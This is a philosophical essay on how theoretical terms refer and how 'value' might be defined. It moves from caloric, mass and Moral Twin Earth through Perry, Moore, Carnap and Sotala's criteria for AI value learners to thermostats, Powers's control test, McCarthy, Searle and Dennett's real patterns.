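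Lewis was partly answering Putnam, who had argued, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that reference is indeterminate because any theory has interpretations that nobody intended. People who make predictions already rely on something like Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural properties, which is a reason to doubt that he simply defined "refers" so that we come out right. No one who had used a thermometer up to 400 degrees would expect everything to jump by 50 at 401, and it would be odd if our words referred to quantities too unnatural for us to use in predictions. Naturalness doesn't override use, though, and "weekday" names an unnatural collection of days because people use it that way.

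### Caloric and mass

The causal theory explains so well how people can refer to things they don't understand that it seems unable to explain how they could fail to refer. Chemists in the late eighteenth century believed that heat was a substance, caloric. In Antoine Lavoisier's version, some caloric combines with matter and makes it fluid without warming it, while the rest is free and raises the temperature.

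It was a productive theory. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to defend the air thermometer. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the amount of free caloric in each of its molecules. Laplace argued that caloric makes the molecules repel one another, which gives the pressure, and that temperature is the density of the free caloric in the space between them:

P = K₁ρ²c² and T = K₂ρc²

Dividing one by the other gives P/T = (K₁/K₂)ρ. Since density is inversely proportional to volume, P = KT/V for some constant K, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature. This is a good approximation for real gases, even though Laplace derived it from caloric, a substance that doesn't exist. When Joule stirred water with a paddle in the 1840s, the water warmed in proportion to the work he did, but nothing else had cooled, so no one could say where the caloric had come from.

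Still, the energy of moving molecules was causing the melting and warming that chemists attributed to caloric. If a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, "caloric" referred to that energy. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the general complaint that the causal theory makes it too easy for a term to refer. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, concludes that only a theory that combines causes with descriptions can account for terms that fail to refer. On such a theory, the cause must also fit at least part of what people say about it.

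Laplace used both "caloric" and "temperature" in his equations, and he was wrong about temperature too, since he thought it was a density of caloric. Yet only "temperature" referred to anything. Chemists had introduced "caloric" for a substance, and they already had "heat" as a word for whatever warms things, so once they gave up the substance, they had no further use for "caloric". Laplace could have given up his whole theory of temperature and still meant something by the word, because he would have gone on using thermometers and expecting bodies in contact to reach the same reading. So whether a term survives depends partly on what its users would be willing to stop believing.

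Newton's word "mass" did neither. Einstein's theory contains two quantities that Newton's followers could have had in mind. Proper mass is the same at every speed. Relativistic mass grows with speed v, and c here is the speed of light:

relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Proper mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion at the speed of an airliner. At six tenths of the speed of light, an object with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Newtonians believed that mass doesn't change with speed, which is true only of proper mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true at all speeds only of relativistic mass. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing settled which of the two they meant by "mass", and that the word partially referred to both.

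Not everyone accepts this. *Meaning spaces* discusses Thomas Kuhn's view that the reference of "mass" was unstable between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Väyrynen notes in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd, by contrast, thinks Newtonians were talking about mass all along. Field's view seems the best of the three, since it doesn't require us to find an intention that no Newtonian had any reason to form.

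These judgments were all made in hindsight. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, suggests judging a term while physicists still use the theory, by asking whether they can specify what the term refers to within the range of conditions where the theory makes accurate predictions.

### Boyd on "good"

Boyd thinks that "good", in its moral use, works like a scientific term. On his version of the causal theory of reference, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. Speakers need to be able to recognise easy cases and have some capacity to improve their use of the word, but they don't need a correct definition.

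Boyd proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of goods together with whatever unifies them. These goods are things people need, including love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and physical recreation. Boyd thinks that they tend to support one another when people have them in moderation, and that social arrangements such as mutual respect and political democracy help to hold them together. On his view, an act is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or what unifies them.

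He compares the cluster to health. No single measurement defines health, but good sleep, strength and resistance to disease go together for reasons that doctors can study. Doctors sometimes settle a hard case in a surprising way. In other cases there is no answer to which of two people is healthier, and a sharper definition would only hide that.

On this view, people can be badly wrong about morality and still be talking about it. Boyd gives the example of biologists before Darwin, who learned an enormous amount of anatomy even though nearly all of them attributed the structure of animals to God's direct planning. He thinks people have similarly learned about goodness from experience, some of it political. He suggests that no one could see how peculiar an evil slavery was until after the first limited democracies.

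Boyd claims only that the view is plausible, and it depends on a large assumption about people. If close friendships regularly reduced people's control over their lives, and democracy made them worse at cooperating, there would be no cluster for "good" to refer to.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against this view by imagining a second Twin Earth. Suppose people on Earth call an act good when it produces the most happiness overall, while people on Moral Twin Earth call an act good when they could will that everyone follow the principle behind it. "Good" plays the same role in both places. People use it when they decide what to do, mostly act on their judgments about what is good, and resent those who ignore them.

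A traveller from Earth says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and her host says it wouldn't. If different properties regulate their uses of "good", the causal theory implies that they are talking about different things, just as a Londoner and a Twin Earther are when they say "water", and that they could both be right. Horgan and Timmons think the two obviously disagree, so they reject the theory.

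Väyrynen replies that they overlooked a condition in Boyd's theory. A community's word refers to goodness only if its members tend to get better at judging what is good. So we should ask what happens on the two planets as people go on thinking, without bias or bad luck.

The two planets' beliefs about goodness might converge. In that case the same property was probably regulating both words from the beginning, and Boyd can agree that the traveller and her host disagreed about it. If the beliefs never converge, the people of at least one planet aren't learning about goodness. They might use "good" for a different purpose, but that would change the thought experiment. Otherwise, they either began with beliefs too far from the truth to build on or reason in ways that don't lead to the truth about goodness. In either case, Väyrynen says, it is no longer clear that their word is about goodness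 at all, and the objection depends on this being clear.

The reply works well for convergence. It shows less about the other case, because an intuition can be unclear without being refuted. If the host tries to stop the traveller from killing someone, it is hard to believe they have no dispute merely because their descendants will never agree. Some philosophers prefer to explain the shared reference in another way. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, derives the stability of "wrong" from a general account of what makes an interpretation correct, together with assumptions about what is in fact right and wrong.

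*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a problem that remains even if Boyd is right about what moral words refer to. A visitor could know everything about the property that Earth calls good and the one that Moral Twin Earth calls good, and still have to decide which one should guide her actions. By contrast, someone who knows everything about H₂O and XYZ has no further question about which is *really* water. The visitor can use a theory of reference to work out what "good" refers to on each planet, but not to decide which property to act on.

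### What "value" would need

The Twin Earth problem does not arise when "value" means what a person cares about. For "value" in this sense to behave like "temperature", there would first have to be several independent ways of finding out a person's values, and their results would have to agree. We can ask her what she values, watch what she chooses, or see which losses she grieves. Five questionnaires with similar wording may agree only because they share the same errors, as five thermometers made from the same glass may.

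Different ways of detecting the same thing needn't agree perfectly. A metal block feels colder than a wooden one even when a thermometer gives the same reading for both. This didn't discredit the concept of temperature, because people found out that metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does. If a woman says that she values her garden but never goes into it, she might be ill, or she might want to impress her neighbours. Either explanation needs its own evidence. Calling her answer distorted only because it doesn't match her behaviour would be like Regnault declaring the crystal thermometer wrong and the glass one right only because their readings differed.

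Agreement between measurements would also need a cause that explains more than those measurements. We can always average a person's scores on three tests, but the average may be no more natural than temperature*. If some state of the person explains her scores, knowing that state should also help us predict what she will do in a new town, with new friends and a different salary.

Whether the term "value" survives also depends on which beliefs about values people would give up. Most of us would accept that a woman can be wrong about her own values, but we would find it much harder to accept that they make no difference to anything she does. If something in her guides her choices but differs in many ways from what we expected, "value" can survive as "temperature" did. The term would be abandoned, as "caloric" was, if we insisted that a person's values are a single ranking of everything she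 might want and there turned out to be no such ranking.

"Value" could also turn out like "mass". A man mostly pursues what he would endorse on reflection. He sees his children, keeps his job and pays his debts, and approves of doing so. As long as the two coincide, nobody has to say whether "his values" refers to what he pursues or to what he would endorse. But when he smokes a cigarette and wishes he didn't want it, the two differ, and the term could refer to either.

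## Choosing a definition of value

If "his values" could refer either to what the smoker pursues or to what he would endorse, a theorist who studies values has to say which she means. Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher at Harvard, thought that everyone who theorises about value has to make this kind of choice. In *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, the first chapter of *Realms of Value* (1954), he complained about critics who reject a definition by saying that it isn't what "value" means. Perry replied that the word has no established meaning to discover. People use it to mean many things, which dictionaries already list. A theorist has to give it a meaning, either by selecting an old one or creating a new one.

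Perry thought some definitions of value were better than others. Nobody could refute a man who said that by "value" he meant a purple cow, but they would have no reason to listen to him.

### Perry's three tests

Perry's own definition is that anything has value when it is the object of any interest. By "interest" he meant being for or against something, as in liking, hoping and fearing. A sudden noise can get our attention without interesting us in this sense. A nurse's concern for her patient is as much an interest as her concern for her pay. More exactly, a thing is an object of interest when expecting it leads someone to act to bring it about or prevent it. Peace has value because people do things they expect to lead to peace. This definition could help Nora and Piet make progress, since it implies that a thermostat has an interest in a warm room only if it somehow expects one.

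Perry thought that a definition of value had to pass a linguistic test, a formal test and an empirical one. The linguistic test matters because the word "value" already has meanings. Parents can call a daughter Rose whatever her colour, but the name's associations make it a poor fit for a heavyweight boxer. Perry thought "value" was a good choice because people already used it for prices as well as for duty and piety. He also warned that the verb is ambiguous, since to value money highly may mean to love it or to judge it more precious than sleep, and a person can do either without the other.

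To pass the formal test, a definition must be clear and must not be circular or contradict itself. Critics had said that Perry's was circular. An addict craves a drug that isn't good, they argued, so it seems that only good interests can make their objects good, which puts "good" in its own definition. Perry answered that the drug does have value as the object of the craving, but the craving is itself the object of opposing interests, such as the addict's interest in his health. We can call the drug both good and bad without contradiction if we say which interest we have in mind, just as we can call a lamp both above the table and below the ceiling.

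For the empirical test, Perry treated his definition as a hypothesis. He hoped it would lead to a systematic description of morality, law, economics, art and religion. If people's interests turned out to explain very little about courts or churches, he would have had a reason to give up the definition, even though a stipulation cannot be false.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good". Suppose we define good things as those in which people take a positive interest. Crowds in Elizabethan London enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear. Someone who knows this can still ask whether bear-baiting was good, and her question is open, unlike the question of whether the crowds were interested in what interested them. Moore concluded that goodness is not the same as being an object of interest. He thought that any other definition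 would fail in the same way, and that goodness must be a simple property which we can recognise but not analyse, like yellow.

Perry objected that people who looked for this simple property often failed to find it, and that the philosophers who claimed to see it disagreed about what they saw. Heat and force had also once seemed indefinable. He could have added that he was choosing a meaning for a word, while Moore's question tests the meaning a word already has. But this would not have been a complete answer, because Moore said he was asking about goodness itself, not the word, and Perry also meant his definition to say what value is.

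The standard reply to Moore is that a true identity statement can seem open to question. In 1750 a competent speaker of English could have wondered whether water was a compound of two gases, although it is. So Moore's question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing. His argument would also imply that no definition could be both correct and informative, since it requires that a correct definition never leave a competent speaker wondering. Rast (2017), in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, adds that someone who has explained what she means by "good" on some occasion needn't also explain why the things she listed are good. We can list the features that make an economy capitalist without showing that each feature is itself capitalist.

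These replies show that Moore didn't prove "good" indefinable, but they don't support any particular definition. A chemist can explain that the question about water seemed open because people recognised water by its look and taste. Perry can similarly explain that the question about bear-baiting seems open because nobody has said whose interests are at stake, and the bear had interests too. Moore could then list everyone's interests, including the bear's, and ask whether bear-baiting was good on the whole. To answer, Perry would need a way to rank interests. In this chapter he says only that the addict's health is superior to his craving "in some sense yet to be examined".

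Moore's question is less of a problem when "value" means what a person cares about. The woman who became a partner in the law firm could have pursued the partnership for ten years and still wondered whether she cared about it. She could have been unsure because she didn't know all the reasons for her own behaviour, so we don't have to suppose that caring is a simple property to explain her uncertainty.

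### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap thought it made no sense to call an explicative definition, or explication, right or wrong. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he proposed judging one by four criteria:

- similarity: we can use the new concept in most of the cases where we used the old one
- exactness: explicit rules connect the new concept with other scientific concepts
- fruitfulness: the new concept helps us to state many general laws or theorems
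- simplicity: the concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow

Carnap's example was fish. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept, which covered almost anything that lives in water, with a narrower one that excludes whales. They could have chosen a concept closer to the old one. But cold-blooded animals with gills have much more in common than animals that live in water do, so the narrower concept let zoologists make more general statements. Carnap was willing to give up a good deal of similarity to the old concept for this.

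We can apply his criteria to Perry's definition and to the economist's utility function, using as a test case the smoker who buys a packet every day and wishes he didn't want it. Perry's definition is closer to ordinary speech, because it lets us say that the smoker values his health. An economist who watches only what he buys will assign smoking a higher number than not smoking. His wish to stop will affect her numbers only if he acts on it, for example by paying for a course.

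Utility is much more exact than Perry's definition, which gives no way to compare the craving with the wish to be healthy. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. However, people's choices often violate the conditions, and then no such numbers exist.

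Utility has also been more fruitful. Economists have used it to build theories of insurance and markets, while Perry's definition has led to nothing comparable. Each definition fits in a sentence, so simplicity doesn't favor either. An insurer would therefore do well to choose utility. A counsellor who wants to help the smoker might prefer Perry's definition, which at least mentions both sides of the conflict.

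### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, thought that Carnap's method changed the subject. In a 1963 essay on Carnap, he wrote that offering a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one is like giving a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

The new partner in the law firm could make the same complaint. She asks whether she ever valued the partnership, and an economist tells her that for ten years it had the highest utility of all her options. The economist has only restated what she chose, which she already knew, and hasn't answered her question.

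Carnap replied in the same volume by comparing everyday language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many things but worse than a special tool for some jobs. Using a special tool, as a surgeon uses a scalpel, does not change the subject. Quine, who doubted Carnap's distinction between convention and fact, agreed with him on this point. In *Word and Object* (1960) he used the set theorists' definition of ordered pairs as his model. It does everything mathematicians wanted pairs to do, so they have no reason to keep asking what a pair really is.

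Quine's example works well because mathematicians agreed about what they needed pairs for. The lawyer wants a concept of value that lets her find out whether she has spent ten years on a mistake. An exact definition that did this would answer her question, even if it surprised her. So Strawson's objection is good against utility in her case, but it doesn't show that every explication of "value" would change the subject.

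### A definition for machines that learn values

Some researchers hope to build AI systems that learn what people value and then act on it. Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, wanted a definition of value for this purpose. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Sotala argues that these researchers have no satisfactory account of what such a system should learn.

He starts by criticizing utility functions. They represent which option a person takes but not why, which he thinks is a bigger problem than the well-known inconsistency of people's choices. In one experiment, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. If we went by their choices alone, we would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

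His other example is from American law, which traditionally gave landowners unlimited ownership of the space above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. The change made air travel possible and presumably took away little that landowners cared about. To see that, we have to know why they had wanted to control the air, which we couldn't learn from a list of their past preferences.

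Sotala then proposes eight criteria. Four concern whether a definition is correct. It should fit what psychologists know about people, allow for how much individuals and cultures differ, make testable predictions and agree with theories in neighbouring fields. The other four concern whether it would help a machine learn values. It should cover even abstract or idiosyncratic values, and it should help us model inner conflicts, changes in a person's values and how she extends them to new situations.

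He himself defines human values as concepts of the kinds of situation in which we have received rewards, which we then come to value for their own sake. He suggests that the brain records their value at least partly in the pleasant or unpleasant feelings that come with them. He acknowledges that the definition falls short of his own criteria. It isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, it doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, and it wouldn't have predicted a finding that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgments about moral dilemmas.

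Nothing on Sotala's list corresponds to Carnap's similarity, but he relies on something like it when he chooses between wanting and liking. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that these depend on different processes in the brain, so a person can want something without liking it. Sotala focuses his definition on liking because his intuition is that the values that truly matter to us involve it, while wanting without liking is closer to compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. He is still using the everyday concept, because his intuition is about which of the two we meant when we spoke of our values.

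### When the dispute is only about the word

Suppose the smoker no longer enjoys cigarettes. An economist's definition may imply that he values smoking more than not smoking, and Sotala's may imply that he doesn't value smoking at all. On Perry's definition, he values both smoking and his health. We can use Chalmers's method of banning the word "value" to find out whether these are three different opinions about the smoker.

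The method resolves an old puzzle about a tree that falls in a forest where nobody can hear it. One person says that it makes a sound, because a microphone would have recorded one. Another says that it doesn't, because a sound is something a listener experiences. If neither may say "sound", they can agree that the tree makes the air vibrate and that nobody has the experience of hearing it. They then have nothing left to argue about, and the microphone was evidence only about how people use a word.

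Without using the word "value", the economist, Sotala and Perry can all agree that the smoker buys cigarettes, doesn't enjoy them and wishes he could stop. They might still disagree about whether he would take a free course on quitting, and about what a machine built to serve him should do, such as fetch his cigarettes or hide them. Both disagreements are genuine, and a dictionary definition of "value" wouldn't resolve either.

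A similar dispute arose in 2025 over *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, an essay by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents. Wentworth wrote that we can find our values by imagining things and noticing which ones fill us with yearning. One reader replied that helping sick friends was among his values, although he found the thought of buying and delivering their groceries merely annoying. Another said that Wentworth was describing what most people call desires. Without using the word "values", they could all agree that the first reader approves of helping his friends and feels no yearning to go shopping. They might then ask a question about him, namely whether his approval or his yearnings have more influence on how he lives.

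### Negotiating over a word

People sometimes keep arguing even when they know they disagree about a word. Two sports reporters who know the same facts about the racehorse Secretariat, for example, may argue about whether he is an athlete. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argued in 2013 that the speakers in such a dispute disagree about how to use the word. Each speaker uses it in the way she thinks best, without saying that she is doing so. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. They think it is often worthwhile, because a word may have an important function whatever it refers to. If officials agree to call an interrogation method torture, for instance, they may have to stop using the method.

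Rast agrees that many disputes about value concern the meanings of words, but doubts that negotiation explains them. He imagines Alice, who says waterboarding is torture, and Bob, who denies it. Alice prefers the United Nations' definition of torture, and Bob prefers an American one that focuses on physical harm. If the existing social role of the word settled the question, Bob would have no reason to reject Alice's definition in a society that tolerated torture, yet they would still disagree about whether waterboarding was torture. If the social role doesn't settle the question, each is promoting the definition that suits their wishes, and they are talking past each other. Rast thinks we normally punish torture because of what it is, and that Plunkett and Sundell reverse this explanation.

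In his own view, a word such as "atom" has a core meaning, which speakers loosely share and which is enough for most conversations. It also has what he calls a noumenal meaning, which people use to try to capture something in reality and may disagree about. "Atom" once meant the smallest indivisible piece of matter, but the definition had to change when physicists discovered that atoms can be split.

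This account suits "atom" better than "torture". Rast says Alice ought to show that the American definition leaves out much of what we commonly think of as torture. She would then be appealing to our shared concept, which the physicists who split the atom didn't do. In the Secretariat case, it is hard to think of anything the reporters have yet to discover. Plunkett also allows that facts about how the world is divided might determine the best use of a word, so he and Rast disagree less than they seem to.

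The meaning of "value" is sometimes open to negotiation too. Suppose a hospital's rules require doctors to respect each patient's values. A woman with dementia once wrote in a letter that she would never want treatment to keep her alive in such a state, but she now seems to enjoy her days. One daughter says her mother's values are in the letter, and the other says they are in what she enjoys now. The daughters may agree about everything their mother feels and remembers. If the hospital banned the word, someone would still have to decide how to treat her, and because the rules use the word, what people decide it means will affect that treatment.

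### Whether to define the word yet

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth rejected Perry's view that theorists can choose what "value" means. He wrote that outside mathematics we don't get to choose the definitions of common words, and that people who try will bring in intuitions that don't follow from their definitions. To check for this, he suggested replacing the defined word with a made-up one, such as "bixness" for "goodness", and seeing whether we still believe the person's claims. Perry, who worried about words that carry meanings from earlier use, could have accepted this check and still held that theorists can choose their definitions.

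Another essay from November 2025, *Don’t use the phrase “human values”*, argues that readers can't tell whether "human" refers to the writer, to most people or to people as they would be after reflection. It adds that the phrase blurs the difference between what people prefer and what is morally good, and that writers often use it while assuming, without argument, that everyone would eventually agree. The essay recommends that writers instead refer to preferences, and say whose, or to moral goodness if that is what they mean.

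Wentworth answered that he keeps the phrase because it is vague. When he talks to newcomers about how to give an AI system any goal at all, they want to argue about which goal it should have, and a vague phrase lets them fill in whatever they like and move on. He also uses "values" as a placeholder for something in people that he can't yet describe and thinks is neither preferences nor utility nor morality.

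The original essayist objected that readers wouldn't know this was what Wentworth meant, and suggested the term "alignment target" for discussions of AI. Wentworth partly agreed. Another reader doubted that "preferences" was any clearer. For example, if a man wants to go to a shop only because he thinks it sells the food he wants, it is unclear whether going to the shop is one of his preferences.

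Wentworth's second reason is better than his first. If each listener fills in a different meaning, they may all agree with the same sentence while believing different things, which is as much a confusion about words as the dispute over the falling tree. Using the word as a placeholder is easier to defend. "Temperature" was a placeholder for two centuries, but physicists could use thermometers to correct their ideas in the meantime, and a placeholder for values needs a similar check.

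*Ah Motiva 2*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher who writes as TsviBT, describes a middle course between fixing one definition of value and keeping the word vague. It compares our present idea of values to a promissory note, because when we use the idea we are betting that we can revise it into something useful, in this case for designing powerful minds whose effects people can determine. An exact definition would make analysis easier, but TsviBT thinks that restricting ourselves to one would stop the idea from growing. The essay instead recommends keeping several provisional concepts that together mark out a region, and expecting them to change.

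One of TsviBT's examples shows what an early definition might leave out. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to settle questions, including questions that nobody has thought of yet. She needn't have an opinion on the budget. If we had already defined values as a ranking of possible worlds, we could construct her ranking only after the parliament had made its decisions. We would then have a list of those decisions, and might miss that she cared about how the parliament made them.

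We can keep several concepts of value and still make each one exact, as De Luc's mercury, alcohol and water thermometers were. We can then find out where the concepts disagree. But TsviBT's bet could fail, and people who are always free to revise their concepts may never notice if it does.

### Testing a concept

This worry was central to another argument in 2025, over *Agent foundations*, an essay by Alex Altair. Altair, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, was trying to explain why this work involves no experiments. The work aims to understand something real, but Altair wrote that the difficulty lies in finding the right concepts for facts we already have. Altair's model was Alan Turing's 1936 definition of computation. Altair doubted that Turing had needed experiments for this, and thought that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory without knowing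 about transistors.

One reader replied that mathematicians produce many elegant structures, that almost none of them describe anything useful, and that we remember the exceptions. The reader added that computation may be unusually easy to define, and that a theory of agents should be able to explain something about humans and existing AI models, which we can already study. Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began with pure thought, including Einstein's about simultaneity. The first reader answered that physicists trusted such ideas only after experiments had corrected or confirmed them.

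Altair then narrowed the claim. The essay hadn't used "experiments" to mean every kind of contact with reality, and the eventual theory was supposed to make testable predictions about current systems. After a little more than three years of work, there was no theory to test yet, and developing one might take a few more years.

That is reasonable to say about an unfinished theory, but Turing's example also shows how people can check a definition before they run any experiments. Alonzo Church had independently proposed a definition of computability that looked very different, and Turing proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. This gave mathematicians good reason to think that both men had found something that existed before they defined it.

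Definitions of value haven't converged like this. Perry's, Sotala's and the economist's disagree even about a single smoker. Perry's concerns what he is for and against, Sotala's what he enjoys, and the economist's what he chooses. But we could find out which of these best predicts whether he will still be smoking in a year.

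## What a thermostat controls, and whether it has a goal

People who disagree about a smoker's values may also disagree about what he will do next year, which nobody can know for certain. A thermostat is much easier to predict, so we can calculate what it will do and then see whether any question about its goal remains.

Nora and Piet's thermostat turns its heater fully on or fully off. The calculations are easier for a proportional thermostat, whose heater gives more heat the colder the room gets.

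### Working out the temperature

Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The dial stands at 20, and the heater gives 900 watts for every degree by which the room is below 20. Call the room temperature T and the outside temperature O. The room settles when it loses heat as fast as it gains it:

100 × (T − O) = 900 × (20 − T)

Multiplying out gives 1000T = 18,000 + 100O, so

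T = 18 + O/10

When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18 and the heater gives 1,800 watts. When it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 19 and the heater gives 900 watts. If the heater jams at 1,800 watts, the room settles 18 degrees above the outside temperature, so the same change in the weather takes it from 18 to 28. A working thermostat cuts the effect of that change on the room from 10 degrees to 1.

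This is a feedback loop. *Feedback* (Pangaro, 2006) diagrams such loops with a sensor that measures the current state, a comparator that subtracts it from the desired state, and an actuator that responds to the difference. The system fails if a disturbance exceeds the range it can handle. When it is 25 degrees outside, our heater is off and the room warms to 25. If the heater can't give more than 2,700 watts, it reaches its limit when it is −10 outside and 17 in the room. Below that outdoor temperature, the room cools by one degree for every degree it gets colder outside.

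William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, devised a test to find out what a system controls. We guess which quantity it controls and calculate how far a disturbance would move that quantity if nothing resisted. Then we apply the disturbance. If the quantity moves much less than we calculated, we look for what is resisting and check that the resistance stops when we block the system's sensor.

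Room temperature passes the test because it was expected to move by 10 degrees and moved by only 1. Strictly, the system controls the temperature at the sensor, which can differ from the room's. The heater's output fails because it doubles when the weather turns cold, and nothing holds it steady. Thick stone walls would also slow the change in room temperature, but they wouldn't prevent it, and they have no sensor to block.

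Powers liked to demonstrate the test with two rubber bands knotted together. He held one end and asked another person to hold the other and keep the knot over a dot on the table. Whenever he moved his hand, she had to move hers to keep the knot in place. She was controlling the position of the knot, though an observer who watched only their hands might have thought she was copying his movements in reverse.

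### Is it aiming at 20 or at 18?

Our thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but the room stays at 18 or 19 for much of the winter. We could say that the thermostat aims at 20 and falls short, or that it aims at the temperature it maintains.

One reason to choose 20 is that the heater stops there. Powers defined a system's reference level in this way, as the value at which it no longer acts on the quantity it controls. But we can rewrite the rule for the heater's output:

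900 × (20 − T) = 1,800 + 900 × (18 − T)

The right-hand side describes a heater that gives a steady 1,800 watts and corrects any departure from 18. Its output is the same as the original rule's at every temperature. A manufacturer could print 18 on the dial where it now says 20, and customers in cold places would probably find the new dial more accurate. The reference level is 20 if we count from zero output, and 18 if we count from the output on a freezing day.

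An engineer could nearly eliminate the difference between the two. With 9,900 watts per degree instead of 900, the room would settle at 19.8 + O/100. Or she could build a thermostat that keeps increasing the heat while the room is below 20 and reducing it while the room is above. The room would then settle at exactly 20 in any weather the heater could handle. So the ambiguity comes from this kind of thermostat, not from control in general. Powers's test gives the same result either way, because it measures how strongly the system resists a disturbance and doesn't depend on the dial.

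### McCarthy's faulty heating

McCarthy, who gave his thermostat the goal that the room should be OK, set conditions for ascribing beliefs and goals to machines. The beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with what it observes, and lead it to do what would achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what it does, which rules out beliefs for stones. A thermostat meets these conditions. McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs was more useful when we consider all possible thermostats, because they measure temperature in many ways but we can ascribe the same beliefs to them all.

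He found a better example in his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was true. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs and attempts had given him a short list of things to check. He was also willing to say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it.

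McCarthy's account doesn't determine whether our thermostat's goal is 18 or 20 degrees, because we decide which sensor readings to label "OK". If we label only 20 "OK", then on his account the thermostat believes all winter that the room is too cold.

Searle's main reply, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), was that the study of the mind begins with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He concluded that a theory is refuted if it implies that thermostats have beliefs.

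Searle also had an argument that doesn't rely on this starting point. He imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside thought he spoke Chinese. He would still not understand any Chinese. So a system can respond in all the right ways without its states meaning anything to it. In later work he compared saying that a machine has beliefs to saying that a lawn is thirsty, which we say without thinking the lawn wants water.

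McCarthy had already granted part of this when he wrote that a thermostat needn't understand the concept of "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. Searle's first argument is also weaker than it looks. Ishmael was just as sure that whales were fish, and an investigation of animals could still give people a good reason to stop calling them that. But Searle does show that McCarthy needs such a reason. Finding a stuck valve more quickly is a reason to talk about a thermostat's beliefs, but not yet a reason to think they are the same sort of thing as a plumber's.

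### Dennett's patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for that reason in prediction. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

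He saw that this might count too many things as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there, but we can predict that it will stay put without attributing either to it. The case for a thermostat is a little stronger, since a guest who knows only the dial setting can predict that opening a window will turn the heater on.

Dennett didn't think a simple thermostat has beliefs about warmth in particular. If we connected the same mechanism to different equipment, it could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. As we give a thermostat more ways of detecting cold and dealing with it, fewer interpretations fit. Dennett thought real beliefs don't suddenly begin at any point in this series.

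If someone has a goal only because it is useful to describe her that way, her goals seem to depend on who is describing her. *The intentional stance* describes Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so it might seem that we have none relative to them, and that whether someone has beliefs depends on the observer. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing patterns in our behaviour that are "perfectly objective". Suppose they watch a stockbroker order some shares, and predict every movement of her fingers. She could have telephoned the order or sent it in writing, with the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see what these different movements have in common, they have missed something about the world.

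Dennett gave a more exact criterion in *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern is real if using it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing every item would. Listing the colours of 900 black or white dots in a picture takes 900 binary digits, or bits. If the dots form regular stripes except for nine that are the wrong colour, we can describe the stripes briefly and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate each exception, so all nine take 90 bits. If a coin toss had decided the colour of every dot, we would almost certainly find no such saving. The stripes would make a shorter description possible even if we chose not to use them.

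Our thermostat's behaviour contains a real pattern by this standard. If we had a year's hourly readings of indoor and outdoor temperatures, we could delete the indoor readings for the days when the formula applies and recover them from T = 18 + O/10. But that formula is about the heater's power and heat loss through the walls. "It wants the room at 20" is shorter but less accurate, and anyone who has the formula doesn't need that description, whereas nobody has a formula like this for a stockbroker.

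*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes this difference a condition for attributing a goal. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation is likely to cover just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food unifies behaviour that its physiology doesn't. One mechanism explains everything our thermostat does, so on this condition we don't need to attribute a goal to it, even though the pattern in its behaviour is real.

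The harder objection to Dennett is that several patterns in the same behavior may be real at once. He accepted that two people might ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same person, that each might predict her well but make different mistakes, and that there might be no further fact about which of them was right. A critic will say that this makes her goals a matter of choice. Dennett could answer that we choose which description to use but not how often it fails. That is a good reply to someone who says that any description will do, since "the stockbroker wants to lose all her money" would fail constantly. But it doesn't guarantee that each person, or each thermostat, has one correct set of goals.

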